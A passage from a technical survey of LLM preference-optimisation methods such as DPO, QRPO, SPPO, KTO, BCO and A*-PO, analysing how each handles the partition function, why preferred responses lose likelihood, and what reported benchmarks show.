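with one normaliser for all states. A longer attempt still contains more copies of β log Z than a shorter one. Shi and colleagues therefore divide each attempt's discounted reward by 1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1), where γ is the discount factor and T the number of steps, which leaves exactly one copy on each side.

The occupancy measure depends on the environment's unknown transition probabilities, but these are the same for the policy and the reference, so they also cancel. The resulting DPO loss multiplies the log-ratio at step t by γ^t (1 − γ^(T−t))/(1 − γ^T). With three steps and γ = 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.43 and 0.14. Early actions get more weight because they influence every later state.

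Shi and colleagues concede that this is an approximation, since there may be no policy that produces the ideal occupancy measure. Dividing by length also assumes that preferences reflect average reward per step instead of total reward. In their tests, the gains over DPO were mostly small. With Llama-2-7B and noisy rejected attempts, their method raised the average reward from DPO's 0.641 to 0.666 on a simulated shopping site, but lowered it from 0.474 to 0.433 on familiar household tasks. With cleaner data, it raised the average from 0.685 to 0.724 on familiar science tasks, and hardly changed it on shopping or on unfamiliar science tasks.

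### The same loss for very different policies

Even when the normaliser cancels exactly, the loss constrains only the gap between the two responses being compared. In the earlier three-response example at β = 0.5, only A is correct. The preference data compare only A with B, and A wins 73.1% of the time.

| Policy | A (correct) | B | C | Log-ratio of A | Log-ratio of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
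| Reference | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Target | 45.1% | 18.3% | 36.6% | 1.51 | −0.49 |
| DPO with separate logits | 27.7% | 11.2% | 61.1% | 1.02 | −0.98 |
| Collapsed onto C | 1.0% | 0.4% | 98.6% | −2.30 | −4.30 |

The last three policies have the same gap of 2 and therefore the same DPO loss, although their accuracy ranges from 1% to 45%. A squared-residual loss with the correct log Z would fix the two log-ratios separately and rule out the last two policies. If the data also compared A with C, DPO would fix the gap between them, and the requirement that probabilities sum to one would then determine the level. Real preference data contain only two of the vast number of possible responses, so the level depends on how the network generalises.

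Gradient descent reaches the third policy when each response has its own adjustable logit. DPO then raises A's logit, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged, so A's probability can only rise. A's probability can fall only if the responses share parameters, as they do in a language model.

### Evidence of likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of preferred responses while the loss improves. They call it benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

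Their simplest experiment removes most of the complications of real training. Each prompt contains a statement, and the model replies with a single token indicating whether it agrees. After a round of supervised training on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt and repeated this ten times for each pair of tokens. The table shows the largest average fall during training.

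| Model | Preferred / rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Forms of "sure", but also Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Forms of "no", but also Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Forms of "no", but also yes, Yeah |

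The first case is harmless, since the model still agrees. In the others, the two tokens have similar meanings, and some of the probability moves to tokens with the opposite meaning. Earlier papers attributed the effect to long responses, conflicts between training examples or the supervised stage. These cases use one prompt and one-token responses, and Razin and colleagues found similar results without the supervised stage, so none of those factors is necessary for the effect.

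A second experiment shows the effect on safety. It sampled two responses per unsafe prompt from each of Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct and labelled refusals as preferable, with a reward model breaking ties. DPO on these pairs should have produced more refusals, but the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on held-out prompts. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Two refusals deserve nearly the same reward, but having one label per pair makes the preference look unanimous, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between their rewards widens.

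A fall in the preferred response's probability isn't always a fault. The target's log-ratio is (r − V*)/β, which is negative for any response whose reward is below the soft value. If both responses in a pair are below it, the target lowers both probabilities. Over fresh samples from the reference policy, the mean log-ratio of any policy equals −KL(π_ref || π), which is never positive. For the target in the running example, it is −0.294. So when both responses come from the reference policy, the log-ratios of preferred responses can rise on average only if those of rejected responses fall by more. Neither point justifies the result of the refusal experiment, because a refusal was the best available answer.

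Razin and colleagues observe that DPO often improves general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is mostly benign there. However, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links displacement to reports that DPO harms mathematical reasoning, since few responses to a mathematical problem are correct and any probability they lose is likely to go to wrong ones.

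### Why the preferred response falls

Write s_w and s_l for the gradients of log π(y_w|x) and log π(y_l|x) with respect to the network's parameters. A small training step that pushes along s_w with weight d_w and against s_l with weight d_l changes the preferred response's log-probability at the rate

d_w ‖s_w‖² − d_l ⟨s_w, s_l⟩.

*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives this for a wide range of preference losses. The first term pushes the preferred response up directly. The second is a side effect of pushing the rejected response down. It is harmful when the two gradients point in similar directions, as they usually do. In DPO the weights are equal. If ‖s_w‖ = 1, ‖s_l‖ = 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, the inner product is 1.6. The preferred response then changes at a rate of 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and the rejected one at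 1.6 − 4 = −2.4, so both fall while the gap between them grows.

The same formula suggests a remedy, which is to keep d_w/d_l in the range where the preferred response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. In this example, that range is 1.6 to 2.5. Chen and colleagues adjust the ratio during training to keep it in such a range, and report better likelihoods across several losses and improved benchmark scores in some settings. The formula describes only one small step on one pair, so it predicts the direction of movement but not where a full run will end.

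Razin and colleagues reach a closely related condition from the model's hidden embeddings, the internal vectors from which it predicts each next token. They add up these vectors over the preferred response to get H_w, do the same for the rejected response to get H_l, and define the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, as

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖².

A high CHES score predicts displacement. The derivation makes the simplifying assumption that the embeddings are freely trainable, so the researchers tested the score on real datasets. They trained separate models on groups of 512 pairs taken from five points in the CHES ranking. The probability of the preferred responses always fell more in higher-scoring groups, and it rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits between the two responses, which earlier work had proposed as an explanation, did not predict displacement.

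In the safety experiment, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall in refusals and raised the refusal rate more than adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses did. Keeping 15% also worked, but when more pairs were kept, refusals fell again. The drawback of this filtering is that it discards at least 85% of the dataset, and *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs. Its curriculum method, MixDPO, keeps them, and on a Llama-3-8B model it outperformed both DPO with a supervised term and DPOP, a variant that penalises falls in the preferred response's probability.

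Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, offer an explanation based on the objective instead of the gradient. They prove that the DPO loss fits the usual objective and one that penalises only responses in the dataset equally well. In the second objective, each response in the dataset contributes π_ref(y|x) t log t to the penalty, where t = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Because t log t is lowest at t = 1/e, lowering a response's probability to 37% of its reference value reduces the penalty. Under the full KL divergence, probability removed from one response must go to others, where it adds at least as much penalty as was saved. There is no such offset if the probability goes to unseen responses that carry no penalty. Whenever some unseen response has a reward at least as high as those in the data, the optimum cuts every response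 in the data to at most 37% of its reference probability.

This proves that the loss cannot distinguish a good objective from a bad one, but training need not follow the bad one, as the policy with separate logits in the table shows. Pipano and colleagues' remedy, SquaredPO, replaces t log t with (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1. In the loss, this divides β by t for each response, so the effective β increases as a response becomes less likely. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries and report less displacement than with DPO and competitive overall performance.

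### Is the missing normaliser to blame?

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, attribute displacement to the cancellation itself. They argue that because Z(x) drops out of the loss, the loss does not reward preserving a good estimate of it, and that two responses per prompt provide too little information to normalise the rewards properly. In their example, a reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the only preference in the data is for B over A. Training lowers the likelihoods of A and B and leaves C's unchanged. The partition function falls below 1, and renormalising then raises C's probability.

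A language model cannot go through this sequence because its softmax makes the probabilities sum to one after every update. It has no separate unnormalised likelihood for C that could stay constant while A and B fall. Im and colleagues accept elsewhere in the paper that a softmax policy's partition function is always 1, which undermines the illustration. Supplying the true Z(x) wouldn't help DPO, because any value cancels from the difference.

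A weaker version of the argument is still correct. Cancellation makes displacement possible because it removes the equation that would have fixed each log-ratio separately. But the overlap between gradients, not cancellation, explains why the preferred response's probability falls instead of rising. The overlap also predicts which pairs will cause the most displacement.

The proposed remedy adds a penalty to the loss:

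λ (log [(π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x)) / (π_ref(y_w|x) + π_ref(y_l|x))])².

This discourages any change in the pair's total probability. In the three-response example, it would rule out the collapse onto C. But the target raises the total for A and B from 40% to 63.4%. Holding the total at 40% with a gap of 2 gives an accuracy of 28.4%, below the target's 45.1%. Conserving the total is a sensible default when nothing is known about C, but it does not restore the normaliser.

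For real text, Im and colleagues replace each response's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, because whole-response probabilities are tiny and sensitive to length. The penalty then no longer measures total probability. If every token in a 300-token response becomes 1% less likely, the response's probability falls by 95%, but the geometric mean falls by only 1%. If both responses change this much, the penalty is about 0.00001 at λ = 0.1, the largest value they tried.

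They trained three models on a general preference dataset. The full method, N-DPO, also uses length-normalised log-ratios in the DPO loss itself. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the average change from the reference model on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

| Model | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, N-DPO | Benchmark change, DPO | Benchmark change, N-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
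| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.7 | 25.5 | −2.8 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 | 25.0 | −3.3 | +3.0 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 9.0 | 9.9 | −1.6 | +0.7 |

N-DPO is better throughout, although Llama's win rate rises by 15% in relative terms, not the "> 20%" given in the abstract. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the penalty. In a separate comparison with length normalisation alone, the penalty added between 0.7 and 1.9 points to the length-controlled win rate. N-DPO's scores differ between the two sets of results. For Llama, N-DPO scores 25.0 in the table above but 29.4 in the separate comparison, where length normalisation alone scores 28.5, which is also higher than the 25.0 in the table. The selected N-DPO runs also used learning rates about three times as high as the DPO runs. Adding the penalty to SimPO, which has no reference model, lowered the length-controlled win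 rate on Mistral and Llama. It raised the win rate on OLMo, but OLMo's benchmark average fell by a further 4 points.

N-DPO also had a mixed effect on displacement. On Llama, preferred responses kept roughly their original likelihood under N-DPO. On the other two models, the average change in log-probability per token was more negative with N-DPO than with DPO (−0.48 against −0.30 for Mistral, and −0.38 against −0.16 for OLMo).

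Im and colleagues found that most tokens in Llama's responses changed by less than 2.5 in log-probability under DPO, but the largest drop in a response was typically about 10. A few tokens can therefore account for much of the fall in a response's likelihood while the rest of the text barely changes, which would help explain why DPO models write well despite displacement.

The comparison with older remedies supports this. DPOP improved the benchmark average on all three models, but its AlpacaEval 2 win rate on Llama was 15.9, below both DPO's 21.7 and the untrained model's 18.8. Adding a supervised term to DPO reduced the win rate to 4.1. Both remedies directly train the model to keep the preferred responses likely, and on this test that made its own responses worse.

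## Making the normaliser known in advance

Training on single responses instead of pairs requires a value for log Z(x). One way to avoid estimating the sum is to change the reward so that a formula gives Z exactly. A cruder way is to assume a value and accept the error if it is wrong.

### Replacing rewards with quantiles

Because Z(x) is the moment generating function of the reference policy's rewards, knowing their distribution is enough to calculate it. QRPO, the method that Matrenok and colleagues propose, makes the distribution known by replacing each reward with its quantile:

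u(x,y) = Pr[ r(x,y′) ≤ r(x,y) ], with y′ drawn from π_ref.

A response that scores at least as well as 90% of reference responses gets a new reward of 0.9. If rewards are continuous, so that ties never occur, a random reference response has a 90% chance of a quantile of 0.9 or less, a 50% chance of 0.5 or less, and so on. The new rewards of reference responses are therefore uniform between 0 and 1 on every prompt, whatever the original rewards looked like. Averaging exp(u/β) over a uniform distribution gives

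Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

When β is 0.1 or less, the −1 is negligible and β log Z is 1 + β log β. With h(y) for the policy's log-ratio, the squared-residual loss becomes

L = E[(u(x,y) − 1 − β log β − β h(y))²].

Before training, the trainer samples n reference responses for each prompt, scores them and stores the rewards. The quantile of a training response is the share of stored rewards at or below its own reward. Gradient descent then minimises L without generating any more text.

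The trainer still has to estimate a quantile from samples, but this is far easier than estimating Z. The quantile's standard error is √(u(1 − u)/n), which is at most 0.16 for 10 samples, whereas estimating Z would take around 10^40 samples for normally distributed rewards at β = 0.1. The estimated quantile is also unbiased, unlike log Ẑ. A squared loss fits the average of noisy targets, so the noise slows training but doesn't change the solution, provided the network doesn't memorise individual prompts.

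### How good a response has to be

Training starts with h(y) = 0, so the first update raises the probability of a response only if its quantile exceeds β log Z. At β = 0.1 this threshold is 0.77. (The running example has the same soft value at β = 0.1, but only because its accuracy is also 0.1.)

| β | Threshold β log Z | Reference responses above it | Factor for the best response | Target's KL from π_ref |
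|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.770 | 23% | 10 | 1.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.954 | 4.6% | 100 | 3.61 |
| 0.001 | 0.993 | 0.7% | 1,000 | 5.91 |

Since every prompt has the same reward distribution, every prompt also has the same KL divergence at the optimum, log(1/β) − 1. With raw rewards, it can differ between prompts. The divergence is also much smaller than for a typical raw reward. At β = 0.1 it is about 1.3, compared with 50 for normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1, so QRPO needs a lower β to move the policy equally far. Matrenok and colleagues note that QRPO's target policy is close to the distribution of the best of N reference responses, with N = 1/β + 1, or 11 at β = 0.1.

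The threshold explains some drops in probability that might look like the displacement seen with DPO. In one preference dataset, preferred responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and rejected ones 0.45. At β = 0.1, QRPO made the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. At β = 0.01 and below, both became less likely, as expected when the threshold is above 0.91.

With few stored rewards, the threshold becomes coarse. Three stored rewards allow only the quantiles 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, so at β = 0.1 a response has to match or beat all three to meet the threshold. A response of median quality does so one time in eight, and training then raises its probability when it should lower it.

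### Comparison with DPO, REBEL and SimPO

Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each method, varying the data source, learning rate and β, and selected the best on validation data. The first four rows give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last gives the average percentage of tests passed on LeetCode programming problems.

| Model and training data | DPO | REBEL | SimPO | QRPO |
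|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 46.3 | 49.2 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 39.5 | 47.0 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 40.7 | 44.0 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 | 38.8 |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode | 30.2 | 26.1 | 22.3 | 32.7 |

QRPO is first or tied for first in every row, but its advantage on Mistral is negligible. On LeetCode, it leads DPO by 2.5 points on a test set of about 110 problems, and the two scores have standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.4. REBEL also uses numerical rewards, but here it used raw ones, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of a known normaliser from the benefit of quantile rewards.

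When the reference model had written the training responses, the reward after training rose steadily with the number of reference samples. One to three samples were almost enough when a stronger model had written the responses, because most of those responses scored higher than nearly everything the reference model wrote. In the table, the Magpie-Air models used one sample per prompt, the UltraFeedback models three, and the LeetCode models 20.

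The best chat results came at β = 0.0003, where the threshold is 0.998. With one stored reward, a response that matches or beats it has a quantile of 1 and starts 0.002 above the threshold, while a response that loses to it starts 0.998 below. The first updates therefore push losing responses down about 400 times as hard as they push winning ones up. Setting β log Z to 1 would have given almost the same updates, so the chat results are weak evidence for the exact formula. Matrenok and colleagues consider such a low β risky for general-purpose training. They found that models improved rapidly and later deteriorated sharply, probably because nothing controls where the removed probability goes.

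### What the quantile leaves out

A quantile preserves the order of the rewards but not the distances between them. If the reference model's answers to a prompt are all nearly equally good, QRPO pushes the policy towards the top-ranked ones as hard as it would if they were far better than the rest. A trainer can reshape the quantile with any increasing function f, and Z becomes ∫₀¹ exp(f(t)/β) dt, which is a single number for each β. Choosing f(t) = log t makes the target exactly the best-of-N distribution, although it did slightly worse than the plain quantile in preliminary tests. Since f is the same for every prompt, it can't restore differences in scale between prompts.

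Quantiles also stop being informative once the policy is clearly better than the reference model, because nearly all the policy's responses then score close to 1. Matrenok and colleagues suggest training in rounds and refreshing the reference. Recomputing the quantiles each round changes the reward, so the values of 1/β no longer simply add across rounds. Two rounds at β = 0.1 multiply the best response's probability by 10 × 10 = 100, compared with 20 for one round at β = 0.05.

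Ties are a more serious problem. In the running example, a wrong answer does at least as well as the 90% of reference responses that are also wrong, so its quantile is 0.9, and a correct answer's is 1. Both exceed 0.77, so at β = 0.1 the uniform formula would make right and wrong answers alike more probable. For rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues give a separate formula:

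Z(x) = Σ_i P(r_i) exp(F(r_i)/β),

where P(r_i) is the share of reference responses with reward r_i and F(r_i) the share with that reward or less. Here this gives β log Z = 0.916, which lies between the two quantiles as it should. But P and F have to come from samples, and if all the sampled responses are wrong, right and wrong answers both have a quantile of 1 and training learns nothing from the prompt.

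Even with the exact P and F, the quantile gap between right and wrong answers equals the reference model's accuracy. Here that gap is 0.1, compared with 1 for the raw reward, so at β = 0.1 the target is only 23% accurate instead of 99.96%. On a prompt that the reference model solves once in a thousand attempts, the gap is 0.001, so training hardly changes the policy on the prompts where it most needs to improve. QRPO therefore suits reward models better than right-or-wrong checkers. In the LeetCode experiment, Matrenok and colleagues avoided a binary reward by using the fraction of tests passed, which they treat as continuous.

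### Assuming an average win rate of one half

Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), from Wu and colleagues, also uses a reward between 0 and 1, namely the response's win rate. This is the probability that a preference model prefers the response to another one drawn from the current policy. Training runs in rounds, with the previous policy as π_ref. SPPO fits the single-response squared residual and replaces log Z(x) with 1/(2β), which amounts to assuming a soft value of one half:

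L = E[(h(y) − (win rate − ½)/β)²].

A response that wins more than half its comparisons becomes more likely, and one that wins fewer becomes less likely.

Every win for one response is a loss for another, so a policy's average win rate against itself is exactly ½. SPPO's constant is therefore the mean reward. By Jensen's inequality, it is never above β log Z(x), and the two are equal when all responses have the same win rate. Wu and colleagues justify the constant by assuming that each comparison is a coin flip, so every response wins half of a large number of comparisons. At the other extreme, if the preference model ranks all responses in a strict order, a response's win rate is its quantile and Z is the same as in QRPO. In the running example, if correct answers always beat wrong ones and equal answers tie, a correct answer's win rate is 0.95 and a wrong one's is 0.45.

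| β | β log Z, coin flips | β log Z, running example | β log Z, strict ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.513 | 0.541 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.726 | 0.770 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.948 | 0.993 |

The constant is a good approximation at β = 1, but the experiments used β = 0.001 (the paper's η = 1,000 is 1/β). With a strict ranking, log Z would be 993 instead of 500. As in other off-policy training, a constant that is too low pushes up the probability of every training response, which was probably useful here. For each prompt, Wu and colleagues sampled five responses and trained on the best and the worst. If every comparison is decisive and each response ties with itself, their estimated win rates are 0.9 and 0.1. A constant of ½ then makes the best response more likely and the worst less likely, whereas the accurate value of β log Z, 0.993, would make both less likely.

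The resulting targets for the log-ratios are +400 and −400, and +400 may be impossible to reach. A response with a log-probability of −250 under the reference policy can't have a log-ratio above 250. In practice, the constant determines which responses' probabilities to raise and how strongly, and training ends long before the policy fits the targets.

Three rounds of SPPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 17.1% to 28.5%. The best round of DPO in the same setup reached 24.2%, and a publicly released model trained with three rounds of DPO reached 26.4%. Wu and colleagues suggest tuning the constant between ½ and 1 but report results for only one value, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from this choice. Unlike DPO, SPPO sets a separate target for each response, which should help keep the preferred one from becoming less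 likely.

### KTO's reference point

KTO learns from unpaired ratings, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, base their loss on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. With both classes weighted equally, the loss for one response is

1 − σ(β[h(y) − z₀]) if the response is good,
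1 − σ(β[z₀ − h(y)]) if it is bad,

where z₀ is the reference point, defined as KL(π || π_ref), the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses. Training treats z₀ as a constant and does not differentiate it.

This average can take the place of the normaliser. At the target policy, h(y) is r(x,y)/β − log Z(x), and averaging over the target's responses gives z₀ = E[r]/β − log Z(x). Subtracting one from the other cancels log Z(x):

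β[h(y) − z₀] = r(x,y) − E[r], with the average taken under π*.

In the running example at β = 0.5, z₀ is 0.408. The expression is 0.549 for a correct answer and −0.451 for a wrong one, which are the rewards minus the target's accuracy of 0.451. Matrenok and colleagues describe KTO as simply dropping the partition function, but an exact z₀ for each prompt would remove it legitimately. (KTO's optimum is still not π*, because consistent labels always reward a wider gap between good and bad responses.)

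Sampling from the policy during training is slow, so the usual estimate of z₀ is far from exact. The trainer pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to the next prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative result with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid the matched responses because people often picked them as clear examples of good or bad answers, so their log-ratios are unusually large. They acknowledge that the estimate is biased. It is also a single number for the whole batch, whereas *MR-Align* (2025), which applies KTO to the factual accuracy of reasoning models, defines z₀ as an average over the entire dataset, and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) defines it as a separate KL divergence for each prompt.

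A shared z₀ no longer cancels each prompt's log Z(x). At β = 0.5, the exact reference point is 0.408 for the running example and 0.124 for the earlier prompt that the reference model solves 80% of the time. Their average is 0.266. Under the target, a correct answer to the easier prompt has a log-ratio of 0.190, which is above that prompt's own reference point but below the shared one, so it counts as a slight loss.

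An error in z₀ changes the size of an update but not its direction, because the label determines whether the update raises or lowers the response's probability. The update's weight is proportional to σ(s)σ(−s), where s = β[h(y) − z₀], and is largest when the log-ratio h(y) equals z₀. Suppose β = 0.1 and the log-ratios are 10 for good responses and −10 for bad ones. With z₀ = 0, both have a weight of 0.197. Raising z₀ to 10 changes the weights to 0.250 for good responses and 0.105 for bad ones, so training concentrates on imitating the good responses. Underestimating log Z in the squared residual has a similar effect.

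Ethayarajh and colleagues consider z₀ = 0 acceptable when the reference model has already had supervised training on the same good responses, because their estimate of z₀ then soon approaches zero. Otherwise they recommend estimating z₀. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, removing z₀ lowered the GSM8K score from 53.5 to 49.5 and the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 52.6 to 49.0. Removing it made almost no difference on two other benchmarks. DPO scored 40.0 on GSM8K and 44.1 on BIG-Bench Hard, so most of KTO's advantage on these two benchmarks did not come from z₀.

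### BCO's reward shift

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat the same ratings as a classification problem. The implicit reward β h(y), minus a shift δ, is the classifier's logit, and training makes it predict whether a response is good. Write a for the implicit reward of a good response and b for that of a bad response to the same prompt. The classification loss for the two is

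log[(1 + exp(−(a − δ)))(1 + exp(b − δ))] = log[1 + exp(b − a) + exp(−(a − δ)) + exp(b − δ)].

Without the last two terms, this would be the DPO loss, log[1 + exp(b − a)]. Both terms are positive, so the classification loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss. The bound is tightest when δ is halfway between a and b. Unpaired data do not provide both a and b for each prompt. BCO therefore sets δ to the midpoint between the average implicit rewards of all good and all bad responses, and updates it as a moving average.

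The midpoint δ contains the missing normaliser. If good responses have reward 1 and bad ones 0, the target's implicit rewards are 1 − β log Z and −β log Z, so δ = ½ − β log Z. In the running example at β = 0.5, δ is 0.253, and subtracting it gives logits of +½ and −½. The two extra terms then add up to 1.21, compared with 1.25 when δ = 0. The shift matters far more when both responses have become less likely, as often happens in preference training. With implicit rewards of −9 and −10, the extra terms add up to about 8,100 when δ = 0 but 1.21 when δ = −9.5.

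Like KTO's reference point, δ is the same for all prompts. The required shift is 0.253 for the hard prompt, with 10% accuracy, and −0.405 for the easy prompt, with 80% accuracy. A shared shift of −0.076 gives a correct answer a logit of 0.83 on the hard prompt and 0.17 on the easy one, although both answers have the same true reward. The classifier then pushes harder to raise the probability of the correct answer on the easy prompt, where there is less to gain.

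The derivation also assumes that good and bad responses come from the same prompts. If a deployed model writes well but codes badly, most thumbs-up ratings will be for writing and most thumbs-down ratings for code. BCO therefore multiplies the loss on each bad response by the estimated odds that a rating for its prompt is positive. If 20% of ratings on coding prompts are positive, a bad piece of code gets a weight of 0.25. BCO estimates these odds using a small text-embedding model with logistic regression.

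To test the shift separately, Jung and colleagues trained models of 1.6 billion and 7 billion parameters on two datasets in which every prompt had both a good and a bad response. The classifier without a shift did worse than DPO. Adding the shift improved the win rate in all four combinations of model and dataset, and brought it above DPO's in two of them. KTO gained only about half as much as DPO on one of the datasets, which conflicts with the advantage reported in KTO's own paper. The papers also differ on the logarithm in BCO's loss. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced σ with log σ in KTO, the GSM8K score fell by 11 points, more than it fell when they removed the reference point. They argue that σ does better because its gradient vanishes for responses whose log-ratios strongly contradict their labels, and many such labels are wrong.

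## Estimating the normaliser once, before training

A trainer who wants to keep the original reward can estimate log Z(x) for each prompt. The reference policy and the reward stay fixed during training, so Z(x) does too, and one estimate per prompt is enough. The trainer samples several responses to each prompt from the reference policy, stores the resulting estimate, and then fits the policy's log-ratios by regression. The estimate has to be accurate if the regression uses responses from earlier policies or other sources, but accuracy matters much less if every response comes from the current policy.

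### The two stages of A*-PO

Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, propose a method called A*-PO. Its estimation stage draws N responses from the reference policy for each prompt and stores

V̂(x) = β₁ log[(1/N) Σ_i exp(r(x,y_i)/β₁)].

This stage needs no gradients, so it can run in parallel on fast generation software. The training stage then samples one response per prompt from the current policy and takes a gradient step on

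(β₂ h(y) − r(x,y) + V̂(x))²,

where h(y) is the log-ratio. The stored number replaces PPO's critic and GRPO's group comparison, and A*-PO uses no clipping.

In theory β₁ and β₂ are the same temperature, but Brantley and colleagues set β₁ = 0.5 and β₂ = 0.001 in their experiments, with N = 8. They explain that a large β₁ makes the estimate smoother and a small β₂ lets the policy move further from the reference. The running example shows how much smoother the estimate is.

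| Correct responses out of 8 | Chance | V̂ at β₁ = 0.5 | V̂ at β₁ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 38% | 0.294 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 15% | 0.477 | 0.999 |
| 3 | 3% | 0.611 | 0.999 |
| True V* | | 0.247 | 0.998 |

At β₁ = 0.001, the estimate shows only whether any of the eight responses was correct. If none was, V̂ is 0 and wrong answers contribute nothing to the first updates. If at least one was, V̂ is almost 1 and correct answers contribute almost nothing. Two equally hard prompts could therefore fall into different cases by chance. At β₁ = 0.5, the estimate rises gradually with the number of correct responses.

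However, 0.247 is not the normaliser of the regression that follows. At β₂ = 0.001 the correct log-normaliser is about 998, but the stored value gives 247. An error of 751 would ruin off-policy training, but in on-policy training it drops out of the expected gradient, as any baseline does. Brantley and colleagues prove this for log-linear policies, and the general argument covers any policy. Their runs are very nearly on-policy, since they split each batch of 256 responses into two minibatches and only the second update uses responses from a slightly outdated policy.

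With these settings, A*-PO is better described as a policy gradient with a fixed baseline than as a regression. If a policy always answers the example correctly and keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among correct answers, its log-ratio for each correct answer is 2.3. The regression target for a correct answer is (1 − 0.247)/0.001 = 753, so the loss can never approach zero.

The ablations fit this description. Brantley and colleagues varied β₁ from infinity, where V̂ is the average reward, down to 1/8, and training reward and accuracy improved as β₁ fell. The researchers suggest that a still lower value could set the baseline too high for the model to reach. In the running example, V* is 0.1 at β₁ = ∞ and 0.71 at β₁ = 1/8. The baseline stays fixed throughout training, and the higher value is closer to the average reward of a policy that has improved. They also varied N from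 1 to 32 on a 3-billion-parameter model, and accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, levelled off at about N = 8.

### What the guarantee requires

Brantley and colleagues also prove that A*-PO approaches the target policy's expected reward without a special mechanism for exploring new responses. They assume that the network can represent π*, that the scaled log-ratio |β h(y)| never exceeds a constant C, and that the reference policy solves every prompt with probability at least v > 0. The last assumption makes exploration unnecessary because the reference policy already finds correct answers at a minimum rate.

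After T updates on n prompts, the average shortfall in reward is, with probability 1 − δ and up to constants, at most

(D Reg(T)/(Tβ²))^¼ + (D C² log(1/δ)/(Tβ²))^¼ + (M² D log(n/δ)/N)^¼,

where M is the smaller of exp(1/β) − 1 and 1/v. The regret Reg(T) measures how much worse the sequence of policies fits the losses than the best single policy would. The decoupling coefficient D measures how reliably a small squared error on one policy's responses implies a small error on another's. Because of the fourth root, halving the last term takes 16 times as many reference samples. With v = 0.1 and a small β, M is 10, and reducing (M²/N)^¼ to 0.1 takes a million samples per prompt. The theorem identifies what training depends on, but it can't justify N = 8. It also assumes a single β, unlike the experiments.

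The proof has a gap when N is small. The slope of V* as a function of the reference accuracy p is below β/p, and the proof uses this to bound the error in V̂ by β/v times the error in the estimated accuracy. But the estimated accuracy can be far below v, where the slope is much steeper. In the running example at β = 0.001, the proof bounds the error for a batch with no correct response at 0.001, but the true error is 0.998. The argument works once N is large enough to rule out such batches. For 7,500 prompts that the reference model solves 10% of the time, about 113 samples per prompt give a 95% chance that every prompt gets at least one correct response.

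### Speed and accuracy

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K and on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH. The hours include the estimation stage.

| Method | Training hours | Peak memory | KL from reference | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A*-PO | 11.0 | 76.6% | 0.078 | 76.2 |
| REBEL | 14.7 | 98.8% | 0.124 | 74.6 |
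| GRPO | 20.2 | 77.8% | 0.172 | 73.2 |
| PPO | 20.5 | 92.8% | 0.133 | 74.4 |

A*-PO took 49 hours to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model with responses of up to 16,384 tokens, compared with 88 hours for PPO and 90 for GRPO. Part of the difference from GRPO arises because GRPO was set up to sample two responses per prompt and made twice as many updates. On MATH, A*-PO achieves the abstract's "over 30%" memory saving only against REBEL, and only at the two smaller model sizes. Against GRPO, it saves less than 2%.

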